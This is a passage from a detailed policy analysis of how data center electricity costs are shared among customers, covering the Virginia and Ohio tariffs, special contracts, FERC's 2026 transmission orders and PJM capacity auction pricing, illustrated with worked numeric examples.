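Ohio's commission found better evidence in its own case. Central Ohio had a peak demand of about 4,000 megawatts, and AEP Ohio had signed up customers who would add another 4,400 by 2030, including 4,000 for data centers. Data centers had requested 30,000 more without signing agreements. The company had stopped accepting their requests in March 2023.

Regulators assign costs to data centers mainly through a minimum charge. In Virginia, a data center that reserves 1,000 megawatts must pay for delivery as if it used at least 850, and for generation as if it used at least 600. AEP Ohio's minimum rises with size, from about 60% of reserved capacity for a data center reserving just over 25 megawatts to 85% at about 117 megawatts. Its charge doesn't cover generation, because customers in Ohio buy that separately.

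Both states' minimums are weaker than the one in the worked example, which covered 85% of the cost the data center had caused. The states apply the tariff's usual rates to a percentage of the megawatts reserved. Under averaging, the example's data center would owe $233 million at full use. If it never arrived and paid 85% of that, each household would owe about $601 instead of $530. Ohio's commission agreed with an industrial group that a data center that forecasts its demand accurately should pay the same rates as before. Ohio's tariff therefore addresses empty data centers and bad forecasts, but largely keeps the existing division of costs for a busy data center. It does exclude data centers from two programs that let customers cut transmission charges by using less power at system peaks.

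Contract length matters because the equipment can outlast the contract. If a utility depreciates a power plant evenly over 40 years, it still has 65% of the cost to recover when a 14-year contract ends. In Virginia, a data center that stays after its contract ends keeps paying the minimum charge. If it leaves, other customers have to cover the remaining cost unless someone else needs the capacity.

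Collateral protects against a customer that can't pay. Virginia requires $1.5 million per megawatt, which is $1.5 billion for a 1,000-megawatt campus, or $450 million for a customer with the best credit. Dominion releases a fourteenth of it each year. Ohio requires nothing from companies with a strong credit rating and accepts a parent company's guarantee from the others. Data center companies said this was excessive, and AEP Ohio admitted that it knew of no customer of that size going bankrupt in ten years. But the commission was planning for new companies in a new business, and the record of older customers is weak evidence about them.

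The exit fee stops a customer from avoiding the minimum charge by closing. In Virginia, the fee is whatever remains on the contract, although a customer can give up 20% of its capacity for free with three years' notice, and another 30% if someone else takes it over. An Ohio data center that leaves at the first opportunity has three years left on its contract and must pay three years of minimum charges, so it saves little by leaving.

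Ohio's order requires a data center to reimburse the full cost of building out the grid for it only if the data center cancels, or delays by more than a year, before its power is switched on. Once the power is on, the minimum charge applies. Klaus and MacCarthy describe the requirement more broadly, writing that Ohio makes large customers reimburse 100% of the cost.

Both orders also exempt many existing customers. Virginia's contract-length and collateral requirements apply only to customers who sign and start service from 2027 on, and data centers that Dominion was already serving before 2016 are also exempt from the minimum charges. In Ohio, data centers that had already signed agreements keep the old terms unless they expand by more than 25 megawatts. Those agreements cover roughly 4,000 megawatts, about as much as central Ohio's peak demand at the time of the case.

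Some customers expect the tariff to raise their bills. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites testimony from the association's own expert that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The association had backed the rival settlement, so it isn't neutral, but its point about incentives is reasonable. It notes that AEP told investors the minimum charges were raising its revenue, and a utility with guaranteed payments has less reason to worry about building too much.

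### What the pledge adds to a tariff

Signers of the pledge promise to pay more than either tariff requires. They promise to cover the full cost of the generation they need, while Virginia's tariff guarantees only 60% of the generation charge and Ohio's doesn't cover generation. This voluntary promise could make a real difference, because a company that takes it seriously could offer Dominion a 100% minimum, and nothing in the order suggests that the commission would object.

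The tariffs do much more than the pledge to ensure that companies pay what they promise. The pledge sets no contract length, so a company could pay for unused power for two years, leave, and argue that it had kept its word. It also requires no collateral, which matters more since the July expansion because some of the developers who joined may have weaker credit than Amazon or Microsoft.

Both commissions acted months before the first companies signed the pledge, and their terms apply to signers and non-signers alike.

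The pledge also does not specify what kind of separate rate structure a company should negotiate. Either a public tariff or a confidential contract would satisfy the wording.

### Special contracts

A special contract gives one large customer a negotiated price and terms that no other customer can get. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts with data centers and found that commissions frequently approved them in short orders with little analysis.

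They blame the process more than the commissioners. Commissions routinely grant the secrecy that utilities ask for. Few outsiders take part anyway, because opposing a contract is expensive and any harm to other customers is indirect and comes later. The commission then has little evidence except the utility's, and the governor may already have announced the project.

The utility also has to show what it costs to serve a single customer, which rate cases never attempt, and it can choose a convenient definition of that cost. Suppose the utility in the worked example has spare capacity, so the data center adds only $100 million a year. A contract price of $110 million covers that and leaves everyone else slightly better off. Five years later the spare capacity is gone, and the utility has to build a new plant. If the contract has locked in the price, other customers pay for the plant.

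State laws differ in how strictly they regulate utility contracts. Before approving a contract, Kentucky's commission must find that it covers the added cost of serving the customer and contributes to fixed costs. The commission has rejected a contract with a cryptocurrency company on those grounds. Kansas allows its commission to approve a special rate to promote jobs and tax revenue. Mississippi has removed its commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

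Martin and Peskoe's best evidence that a utility would deliberately shift costs comes from a lawsuit against Duke Energy. To keep a large customer from leaving for a cheaper competitor, Duke offered it a discount worth $325 million. Internal documents, which became public only because the competitor sued, described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The customer wasn't a data center, but utilities have the same incentive when they serve data centers.

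The paper establishes a motive and an opportunity for shifting data centers' costs to households in this way, but it can't show how much has been shifted because the prices are secret. Martin and Peskoe concede that a data center could also overpay under a special contract, though they doubt a utility would attract many customers that way. They want commissions to stop approving these contracts and use tariffs instead, because tariff cases are public and every class of customer has a reason to take part.

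### How costs get past a good tariff

Martin and Peskoe don't think tariffs solve the problem either. New power plants may be the largest source of cost shifts in many states, because utilities traditionally treat their plants as one shared fleet. As in the $583 case, a data center then pays the fleet's average cost, even if the utility built the newest and most expensive plant to serve that data center.

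Indiana Michigan Power expected data centers to raise its peak demand from 2,800 to 7,000 megawatts, and estimated that it might spend up to $17 billion on power plants. It proposed that new large customers commit for 20 years to paying 90% of the cost of the capacity they needed. Consumer advocates thought this didn't go far enough. They wanted a "firewall", under which the utility would buy or build power for data centers separately and charge the cost to them alone. Amazon complained that the utility was putting nearly all the risk on data centers while keeping all the profit. The parties settled, and Indiana's commission approved terms for all very large customers in February 2025.

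Keeping a data center's costs off other customers' bills is also hard. Nevada's main utility proposed to buy power from new clean plants and pass the cost directly to the data center that wanted the power. The commission's staff found that other customers could still pay, because the utility planned to charge them for part of the revenue it would have earned if the data center had been on the standard tariff. The utility later agreed to change the proposal.

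Jacobs, an energy analyst at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (2026) that his group and others consider the protections adopted so far half-measures. He is most worried about power plants. The two orders support this concern, since Virginia's lowest minimum is for generation.

Even a commission that wants to charge data centers for every cost they cause has to decide which costs those are. Suppose a utility closes an old coal plant, expects 50,000 new homes and two data centers, and builds one large gas plant. No accounting record shows whether, without the data centers, it would have built a smaller plant or kept the coal plant open. Martin and Peskoe quote an early authority on utility economics who wrote of "notorious disagreements" among experts about cost allocation. In practice, each side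 hires an expert whose method suits it.

Some costs reach households later, through the next rate case. Virginia regulators postponed the most important decision, how to divide the cost of Dominion's power plants, until their next review of the company's rates, when Dominion must propose new methods. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticized the delay, and the Piedmont Environmental Council (2025), a conservation group, said many issues remained unresolved. Klaus and MacCarthy note that Travis Kavulla, a former head of Montana's utility commission, has also suggested that Virginia may need to adjust its rules so that data centers pay the full cost they impose.

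There is a case for waiting until 2027 to start the new class. The commission wanted two more years of experience with these customers, and it refused to base rates on all the data center spending that Dominion had forecast, counting mainly projects with signed agreements. But it also said that Dominion could later recover any reasonable spending above that level. Meanwhile, a typical household's monthly bill rose by $11.24 in 2026 and is set to rise by another $2.36 in 2027.

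Money that data centers pay under a tariff doesn't automatically reach households either. Ohio's order requires AEP Ohio to propose a way to return exit fees to its customers. Virginia's order leaves the treatment of exit fees to future cases. Groups representing Ohio's cooperatives and city utilities warned that their customers also help pay for AEP's transmission lines, and that nothing guaranteed the minimum charges would reduce those costs. AEP Ohio replied that this was a matter for FERC.

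Virginia's minimum charge also leaves out what Dominion pays for capacity in the regional auction. The state lets some large customers buy generation at wholesale market prices instead of the standard rate. If market prices stayed low, those customers could save money while everyone else covered the cost of Dominion's plants. The commission kept the option but told Dominion to limit it to roughly the amount of power the company has to buy from the market.

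### Do data centers raise or lower rates?

The best-known research comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in California, which worked with the consultancy Brattle. The researchers compared changes in average electricity prices across states with changes in electricity use. According to slides from the laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), prices have tended to fall in states where use grew and to rise where it shrank. High data center demand did not seem to change this pattern.

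The slides also suggest that this is because most of the growth in costs in recent years came from transmission and distribution, while additional power was relatively cheap. Under those conditions, a new customer helps pay for the existing grid without adding much to its cost, as in the $458 case.

The finding is a correlation, and causation may partly run the other way, because companies that use a lot of electricity look for states where it is cheap. A state's average price can also fall without lowering any household's rate. If existing customers pay 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, and new data centers buy a fifth of the state's electricity at 8 cents, the average drops to 14.4 cents although no existing customer's rate has changed.

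Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026) told Montana legislators that the study does not predict prices. Another of the laboratory's presentations, *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, singles out PJM, where data centers have helped raise auction prices, as an exception to the pattern.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a July 2026 update, extended the data through 2025 and looked more closely at how the effects of growth vary. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) describes the findings as largely in line with the earlier ones. Adjusted for inflation, the national average price was only 3% higher than in 2019, as Utility Dive (2026) reported. Without that adjustment, residential rates had risen by 33% and industrial rates by 27%. A cost shift toward households would produce that gap, but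 so would rising spending on local wires, since households use more of the local network. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether costs were shifted.

Charles River Associates, another consultancy, reviewed rates by region and similarly concluded that data centers have generally not raised retail rates, except in parts of PJM. It attributed the largest increases to wholesale prices in the Northeast and wildfire costs in California. Regional comparisons like this can show that data centers weren't the main cause of an increase, but they are less reliable for detecting a cost shift of a few dollars a month within one utility. Virginia's cost-of-service study is more useful for that purpose.

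Forecasts are more pessimistic. ICF projects that rates will rise by 15% to 40% by 2030 and could double at some utilities by 2050. Klaus and MacCarthy present this as what would happen without new tariff structures, not as a prediction of what people will pay. They don't say whether the figures include inflation, which accounted for most of the 33% rise in residential rates in the six years to 2025. If they do, the low end of the 2030 range would be a slower rise than in recent years.

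The projection also depends on how many data centers companies build. If half of the announced projects are canceled, utilities that haven't started building will spend less, but those that have will be left with equipment and nobody to pay for it.

The Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that several things that kept electricity cheap have faded since 2021. Exports and wars have made low natural gas prices less certain, wind and solar power have stopped getting cheaper, and data centers now require major investment in the grid. This is consistent with the Berkeley research. Growth in demand lowered average costs while utilities had spare capacity and cheap new supply, but it will raise them where the next megawatt costs more than the average one.

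The same utility can be in both positions within a few years. Its first data center may lower bills by using spare capacity, while its fifth may require a new gas plant. A commission that wrote its tariff for the first will undercharge the fifth, regardless of what either company has signed.

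## Who pays for transmission lines under federal rules

Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over the total that utilities owe for high-voltage transmission lines. A state commission can set strict terms for data centers, but it does not control that total. When Ohio's cooperatives and city utilities warned that data centers could raise what they pay for AEP's transmission lines, AEP Ohio replied that this was a matter for FERC, which was legally correct.

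### Where federal authority ends

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the electricity. The section leaves retail sales, local distribution and power plants to the states. Because the lines of neighboring states form one connected grid, the law treats nearly all transmission as interstate, even a line that begins and ends in Ohio. The main exception is most of Texas, which has a largely separate grid.

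Two other sections of the act govern how federal rates change. Under section 205, the company that owns a line proposes a rate, and FERC must accept it if it is just and reasonable, even if FERC would prefer a different one. Under section 206, FERC can act against a rate already in force, on its own initiative or after a complaint, but it must find that rate unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before it can set a new one. A transmission owner that wants to charge data centers more can therefore propose a higher rate itself, while FERC needs evidence and usually many months to force a reluctant owner to charge them more.

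Under the filed rate doctrine, a state commission must treat a transmission charge that FERC has approved as a legitimate cost of the utility that pays it. In *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986), the Supreme Court overturned a North Carolina order that had set retail rates as if a utility received more cheap power than FERC had allotted to it. If states could do that, a utility might owe a charge under federal law that state law barred it from recovering from customers. Commissions can sometimes refuse to pass on the cost of a bad choice, such as buying expensive power when a cheaper supplier was available, but a utility can't choose a cheaper transmission grid.

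States still decide how to divide the transmission charge among retail customers. FERC confirmed this in its June 18 order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Ohio's commission can't reduce the total charge, but it can make data centers pay more of it and households less.

### From one new line to every bill in the zone

PJM divides its territory into zones, most of which match one large utility's service area. Suppose a developer asks the local utility for 1,000 megawatts. The utility, which usually owns the transmission lines too, studies the request and decides that meeting it will require a new substation and line.

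The utility then presents the line to committees of interested parties, who can comment on it. PJM checks only that the line won't make the wider grid less reliable, which it calls a "do no harm" test. It doesn't decide whether a local line like this is worth building. The state may have to approve the route.

The cost then enters the utility's formula rate. FERC approves the formula in advance, and the utility updates the figures in it every year, so a new line can raise the charge without a proceeding like a state rate case. The formula produces a yearly revenue requirement for transmission in the zone. Each utility, cooperative or competing supplier that serves customers there pays a share based on its customers' demand when the zone's use peaks, then recovers the money through its own rates. In FirstEnergy's zones, a customer's share depends on its contribution to a single peak, according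 to a May order from FERC (2026).

PJM applies a stricter rule to customers that request new transmission service through its queue. They must pay for all the upgrades that PJM wouldn't have needed without that service. But a data center normally buys electricity from a local utility that already has transmission service. The utility adds the data center to its existing demand and plans the new line itself, and the cost goes into the zone's shared charge.

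The effect depends on how much the new lines cost. In the table below, a zone has a peak of 10,000 megawatts and existing lines that cost $1 billion a year. The data center adds 1,000 megawatts and needs new lines costing $150 million a year. The household uses 3 kilowatts at the peak, and its utility passes on the charge in proportion to that use.

| What happens | Data center's yearly share | Household's yearly share |
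|---|---|---|
| No data center | None | $300 |
| Everyone shares the cost of old and new lines | $105 million | $314 |
| Data center pays only for the new lines | $150 million | $300 |
| Data center pays for the new lines and a share of the old ones | $241 million | $273 |
| Utility builds the lines, data center never arrives | None | $345 |

In this case, sharing the cost adds $14 a year to the household's bill, but it would lower the bill if the new lines cost less than $100 million a year.

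A minimum charge in a state tariff may not help everyone in the zone. The data center pays the charge to its own utility, which can use the money to protect its own retail customers. A cooperative in the same zone gets none of that money unless the utility credits it against the shared transmission charge. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, which represents utilities that depend on other companies' lines, told FERC that state tariffs might not require that credit.

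### Lines that cross zones

PJM uses a different formula for the largest lines it plans for regional grid reliability. It divides half the cost among all its zones according to their peak demand, and the other half according to how much each zone is likely to use the new line, which it estimates from a model of power flows. For smaller lines in the regional plan, it uses only the flow estimates.

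If PJM approved a $1 billion line mainly because of data centers in Virginia, a distant zone with 5% of the region's peak demand would owe $25 million of the half that is divided by peak demand, even if it never used the line. A reasonable argument for this is that a large line can make the whole grid more reliable. But it means customers can pay for a line built for data centers in a state whose commission doesn't set their rates. Their own commission can't change the zone's share, but it can make any local data centers pay more of it.

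The same problem exists in the central United States. Kansas's commission told FERC that the minimum payments it requires of large users protect the state's retail customers from transmission costs those users cause. The payments do not protect customers if the regional operator builds lines for data centers that never open, because existing customers will then have to pay for the lines.

### How much money is at stake

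Jacobs, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, says he has found billions of dollars in planned transmission facilities whose only use is connecting very large data centers. His count is cautious because it excludes shared lines, which avoids disputes over how much of each line is due to data centers. If the companies carry out their plans, serving data centers will therefore cost more than his total. But the total is a construction cost, not the amount households will pay. Data centers pay part of the zone's charge themselves, and utilities may cancel some of the projects.

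Buckeye Power, which supplies Ohio's cooperatives, told FERC that about 10,000 megawatts of growth in Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Buckeye pays transmission charges and wants them lower, so it isn't neutral, and its estimate may include lines that would have been useful without that growth. In 2025, PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32,000 megawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30,000 of that coming from data centers.

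Better estimates would require records of which projects were built for large customers. PJM publishes each project's cost and main cause, such as growth in demand, but FERC found that these postings don't appear to identify those projects. The lack of this information also makes it harder for states to protect households. At a meeting of federal and state regulators in February 2026, the chair of Iowa's commission said that states can't assign a cost to whoever caused it if they can't see the cause.

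### Could a willing company pay for its own lines?

Federal rules may stop a company from covering its own costs even if it is willing to, according to FirstEnergy, as cited in The Next Web. FirstEnergy has about 24,000 miles of transmission lines in the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic.

In June 2026, shortly before the order to PJM, FirstEnergy told FERC that existing transmission rules wouldn't allow the companies that signed the March pledge to pay for the infrastructure they need, because the cost of new lines is spread across the zone, according to Utility Dive. It asked FERC to let utilities charge a data center its share of the existing zonal rate plus an "expansion rate" for the upgrades needed to connect it, under a 15-year contract backed by collateral. If other new customers later connected to the same equipment, they would take over part of the expansion charge.

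The proposal matches the $273 case in the table. FirstEnergy had to explain why the proposal wouldn't break FERC's ban on "and pricing", which means charging a customer twice for the same transmission capacity. FERC generally lets a transmission owner charge either the average cost of the system or the cost of the new facilities a customer needs, whichever is higher, but not both. FirstEnergy argues that its two charges wouldn't overlap, because one covers the existing grid and the other only the new equipment. It points out that FERC has allowed a similar method for natural gas pipelines for more than 25 years.

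The argument is sensible, but it doesn't rule out payment by a willing company. Spreading the cost across a zone is the default billing method, and FERC has already dealt with exceptions. In its order to PJM, FERC cites seven earlier orders on agreements filed by Commonwealth Edison in Illinois, PECO in Pennsylvania and Dayton Power & Light in Ohio. In such agreements, a large customer guarantees a minimum contribution to the utility's transmission costs. Dayton Power & Light, which does business as AES Ohio, made one with Amazon and committed to crediting Amazon's payments against the utility's transmission charge so that other customers would benefit.

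FirstEnergy has been more confident on other occasions. On a 2025 earnings call that Utility Dive covered, chief executive Brian Tierney said the company could agree on terms that "make the data center developers responsible for the incremental investment" and protect existing customers. In comments to Pennsylvania's utility commission, FirstEnergy said its transmission companies had already adopted protections for other customers.

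A data center company can't change the billing by itself. It needs the transmission owner to sign an agreement, file it with FERC and credit the payments to other customers. A guaranteed minimum payment may also be less than the full cost of the new lines, the amount promised in the pledge. FirstEnergy is therefore right that the standard rules don't carry out the pledge, but wrong if it is claiming that those rules prohibit voluntary payments.

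The July expansion has more practical value than the March pledge had, at least for transmission, because utilities that own transmission lines can ask FERC to approve agreements with their data center customers now, without waiting for new rules. It's unclear whether they'll ask for enough. FirstEnergy expected its peak demand to grow by 45% between 2025 and 2035, mostly because of data centers, and it earns a return on the lines it builds to meet that demand.

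Maven Solutions, a consulting firm that works on AI infrastructure, objected that FirstEnergy's plan guaranteed the utility's money while putting all the risk of a bad forecast on the customer. The firm wanted independent engineers to check that utilities weren't building more than they needed, which would be a useful addition.

Charging data centers only for new lines also carries a risk. WIRES, a transmission industry group, told FERC that assigning them all the upgrade costs under the "higher of" policy could in some cases shift other costs to retail customers. For example, a data center that paid only for its own substation might contribute nothing when the utility later replaced an old line that the data center also used. Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Delaware and New Jersey objected in Joint Consumer Advocates (2026) that WIRES had ignored the option of pricing the parts separately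 and had not addressed the risk of lines being left without a customer.

Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), which campaigns for more transmission, concluded that no single method of assigning costs solves every problem. Charging costs more directly to the utilities that serve large customers can still lead to the usual disputes over who caused them. The group also warned that the cost of new lines can enter rates before a data center reaches its expected demand. A data center that eventually covers its share of the costs could therefore still raise other people's bills for a few years.

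### FERC's June orders

On June 18, FERC issued an order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, the Midcontinent and Southwest Power Pool operators in the central United States, and the operators for California, New York and New England. Each operator had 60 days to defend its rules for very large customers or say how it would change them. For PJM, FERC suggested applying the new rules to new customers of at least 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines.

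The orders did not change any rates. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that they neither altered any tariff nor prescribed rules for the operators to adopt. FERC had made only preliminary findings that the existing rules looked unjust and unreasonable. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) thought this approach would protect FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the limits of its authority.

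FERC still put pressure on the operators. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, and that he called this a duty, "not a threat."

The most important proposal for household bills was the cost recovery agreement, which would guarantee the utility a minimum contribution to its transmission costs, backed by collateral. FERC thought the minimum should depend on the number of megawatts requested. In the worked example, a guarantee covering all 1,000 megawatts at the shared rate would reduce the household's charge from $345 to $314 if the data center never arrived. The charge would stay above the original $300 because the new lines cost more than the average.

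FERC's wording leaves room for a stronger requirement, since it also wants the contribution to match the cost of the upgrades. But FERC said it did not intend to change existing regional methods for dividing costs. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that this disappointed consumer advocates from five states, who complained that the order to PJM failed to address who pays for network upgrades. The advocates have a point, because FERC, like Ohio's commission, concentrated on data centers that use less power than they requested and did much less about heavily used ones that need expensive lines.

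The agreement also might not bind the data center. FERC wants it to cover the grid operator, the transmission owner and the customer that buys transmission service, which is usually the utility or supplier serving the data center. That company would have to get the money back from the data center under retail terms that the state regulates. If those terms are weak, the company may try to recover a shortfall from its other customers, including households.

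FERC acknowledged this limit. It said it will be up to the states "to ensure that there is no cost ...", as Latitude Media reported. To help them, it proposed that PJM publish searchable data on the upgrades that large customers need and what those upgrades cost. This may be one of the most useful parts of the order, because a state commission that knows a line exists only for data centers has good evidence for charging its cost to them.

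FERC also proposed cheaper or faster service for data centers that agree to limit their use of the grid and install equipment that enforces the limit. Utilities could then plan smaller upgrades.

In the same order, FERC said it was "encouraged" by the pledge, which it described as a commitment to shield retail customers from higher prices. But it found that PJM's rules appeared to lack adequate protection against cost shifts. Three months after the March signing, FERC still thought customers needed binding agreements.

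### The operators' replies

The replies were due on August 17, but operators could ask for up to 90 more days to prepare their own changes (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). Major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. Five had submitted extensive changes to their rules, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026).

*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, while other grid operators concentrated on flexible use, rules for customers that bring their own power supply, and cost transparency. FERC had suggested taking no more than 60 to 90 days to study a large customer's request. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), an opinion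 article in Utility Dive, argues that PJM's plan would slow down both new power plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want to connect quickly, so his objection is more about speed than household bills.

FERC had already rejected most of an earlier PJM plan in October. The plan would have let PJM cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation, giving data centers a strong practical reason to keep the pledge's promise to "build, bring, or buy" their own supply. FERC said the rules intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The Federal Power Act's boundary between federal and state authority thus limits federal regulators as well as state ones, even when they want roughly what the pledge asks for.

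By early December, FERC had not ruled on the November proposals. Other parties have 30 days to comment, until mid-December, according to the energy research group RMI. FERC said that new rules should avoid disrupting existing agreements, so some data centers with signed contracts may never be subject to them. Until FERC approves a change, PJM's utilities will keep adding the cost of local lines for data centers to the charge that everyone in the zone shares, except where a separate agreement covers part of it.

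## How data centers raise prices in regional power auctions

A data center company can offer to pay for the lines it needs, and a utility can write that offer into a contract. Capacity auctions, most clearly PJM's, are a harder problem because a data center can pay everything it owes and still raise the bills of millions of other customers. On the day of the March signing, *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that energy experts thought the pledge was unlikely to protect consumers from all the price increases data centers cause.

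### From forecast to bill

Capacity is a promise to be available. Power plants sell electricity hour by hour, but a grid operator also has to know that enough of them will be ready on the hottest afternoon of a future year. PJM pays for that readiness through an auction:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a year that starts on June 1, including the data centers that utilities expect to connect by then. It adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather.
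2. Power plant owners offer capacity at a price. So do companies that pay customers to use less in an emergency. PJM counts each plant at less than its full size, depending on how reliably it runs when power is short.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. The most expensive offer it needs roughly sets a single price, which every accepted plant receives. If supply runs short, the price comes from a formula and rises with the shortage.
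4. PJM charges every utility, cooperative and competing supplier for its customers' share of peak demand.
5. Those suppliers recover the money from their customers.

Capacity prices are quoted in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. At $100 per megawatt-day, a 500-megawatt plant earns about $18 million a year on top of its electricity sales.

PJM pays every plant the same price, even though many owners would accept less. If it paid each owner its own offer instead, owners would try to guess the highest price PJM would accept. High prices are also meant to encourage companies to build plants, so PJM normally holds the auction at least three years before the delivery year begins. After delays, it held the July 2026 auction only about 23 months ahead, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

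State commissions don't set this price. PJM proposes the auction rules and FERC approves them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that governors and the regulators they appoint have little influence over PJM. As with transmission, a commission can affect how a utility divides the charge among its customers, but it can't reduce the total.

### A data center that pays its own bill

Suppose a region's existing customers need 95,000 megawatts and the auction price is $100 per megawatt-day. Leaving out reserves, they pay about $3.5 billion a year. New data centers then add 5,000 megawatts of demand. The grid operator has to accept more expensive offers, and the price rises to $300 for everyone.

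The data centers pay their full capacity bill of $0.55 billion a year. The other customers now pay $10.4 billion, $6.9 billion more than before, although they use no more power. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak pays $329 a year for capacity instead of $110, if its supplier passes on the full charge.

Most of the pledge's commitments do not address the rise in auction prices, because neither a minimum charge nor a separate rate structure changes those prices. To compensate other customers, data centers would have to pay them nearly 13 times the data centers' own capacity bill, and none of the five commitments includes such a payment.

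Most of the extra money goes to existing plants that would have been available for $100. Utility Dive reported that PJM's July 2026 auction should bring Constellation Energy about $2.2 billion, Vistra $1.3 billion and Talen Energy $1.2 billion. All three companies own existing plants.

A price could plausibly triple when demand grows by about 5%. PJM's price rose from $29 to $270 between two consecutive auctions, although changes in how PJM counts each plant's capacity also affected the increase.

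### When new supply helps

The commitment to "build, bring, or buy" power addresses the auction price because it calls for plants that are new or otherwise add to supply. Whether it protects other customers depends on which plants the data centers use and when those plants are ready.

| What the data centers do | Auction price per MW-day | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrive | $100 | $3.5 billion a year |
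| Buy capacity in the auction | $300 | $10.4 billion a year |
| Sign contracts with existing plants | $300 | $10.4 billion a year |
| Bring enough new plants in the same year | $100 | $3.5 billion a year |
| Bring enough new plants three years late | $300, then $100 | $10.4 billion a year for three years, then $3.5 billion |

Contracts with existing plants don't help other customers, because those plants were already serving them. If the data centers buy 5,000 megawatts from old nuclear plants, they remove their own demand from the auction, but they also remove 5,000 megawatts of cheap supply. The other customers still need 95,000 megawatts and have to turn to the same expensive plants. The contracts protect only the data centers from the higher price, even though the data centers could truthfully say that they had bought all their power.

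A contract with an existing plant can add supply if the plant would otherwise have closed, or if the money pays for an upgrade. The pledge's wording allows for both. But nobody checks whether an owner meant to close a plant, and an owner who wants a data center's business has a reason to claim that the plant was going to close.

Timing is just as important. In the example, a three-year delay costs the other customers about $20.8 billion, which they don't get back when the new plants open. The pledge has no deadlines, so a company could sign a contract for a new plant, open its data center years before the plant is ready, and claim to have kept its promise.

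A company also has to bring more capacity than it uses. PJM aims for 20% more installed capacity than peak demand, so 5,000 megawatts of data centers need about 6,000 megawatts of typical power plants.

Demand has grown much faster than supply. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts of forecast demand growth, according to PJM (2025). The July 2026 auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new capacity, including 208 megawatts from upgrades to existing plants.

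Explanations for the slow response differ. PJM blames the surge in data centers and delays in global supply chains. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026) points to investors' uncertainty about how many data centers will open and how PJM will change its rules. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent power producers, said in a press release quoted by Utility Dive that competitive suppliers had responded with tens of thousands of megawatts of projects but faced barriers to building them. If such barriers exist, even a well-funded data center company could have trouble getting a new plant ready on time.

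### What PJM's auctions have cost

Joseph Bowring runs Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. In Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), he attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers. The table combines PJM's results with the monitor's estimates. The first estimate is the $29.4 billion total minus the other three estimates.

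| Auction | Year covered, from June | Price per MW-day | Total charges | Monitor's data center estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| July 2025 | 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| December 2025 | 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| July 2026 | 2028 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

Press figures differ partly because they refer to different auctions. In criticizing the pledge, The Next Web cited the $6.3 billion from the July 2026 auction, which customers won't start paying until June 2028. In October 2026, Jacobs wrote that the cost of meeting new demand was adding as much as $9 billion a year to bills in PJM. That is close to the estimate for the July 2024 auction, but those prices applied only until May 2026. By October, customers were paying prices set in the July 2025 auction,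 for which the estimate is $7.3 billion.

The totals also overstate what customers pay. PJM (2026) notes that the $16.4 billion isn't the total cost to customers, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices. A utility that owns plants both pays and receives the auction price.

Capacity is only one part of the cost of wholesale power. The monitor attributes 9% of all wholesale costs so far in 2026 to data centers. Total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Wholesale costs are themselves only part of a household's bill.

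PJM announced the July 2026 results nine days before the July 23 event at the EPA. These four auctions had already set prices through May 2029, so nothing signed at the event could change them.

### How the monitor estimates the data center share

The monitor removes existing and expected data centers from the auction's demand forecast, recalculates the result, and subtracts the new total from the actual one.

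In the example, the auction costs $10.95 billion with data centers and $3.47 billion without them, so this method would attribute about $7.5 billion to data centers. But data centers pay $0.55 billion of that themselves, so the monitor's estimates include some money that other customers don't pay.

That share may be small, because most of the data centers in the calculation are new or not yet open. About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion from the December 2025 auction was for unbuilt data centers, according to Utility Dive. If some never open, other customers will have paid a higher price because of demand that didn't exist.

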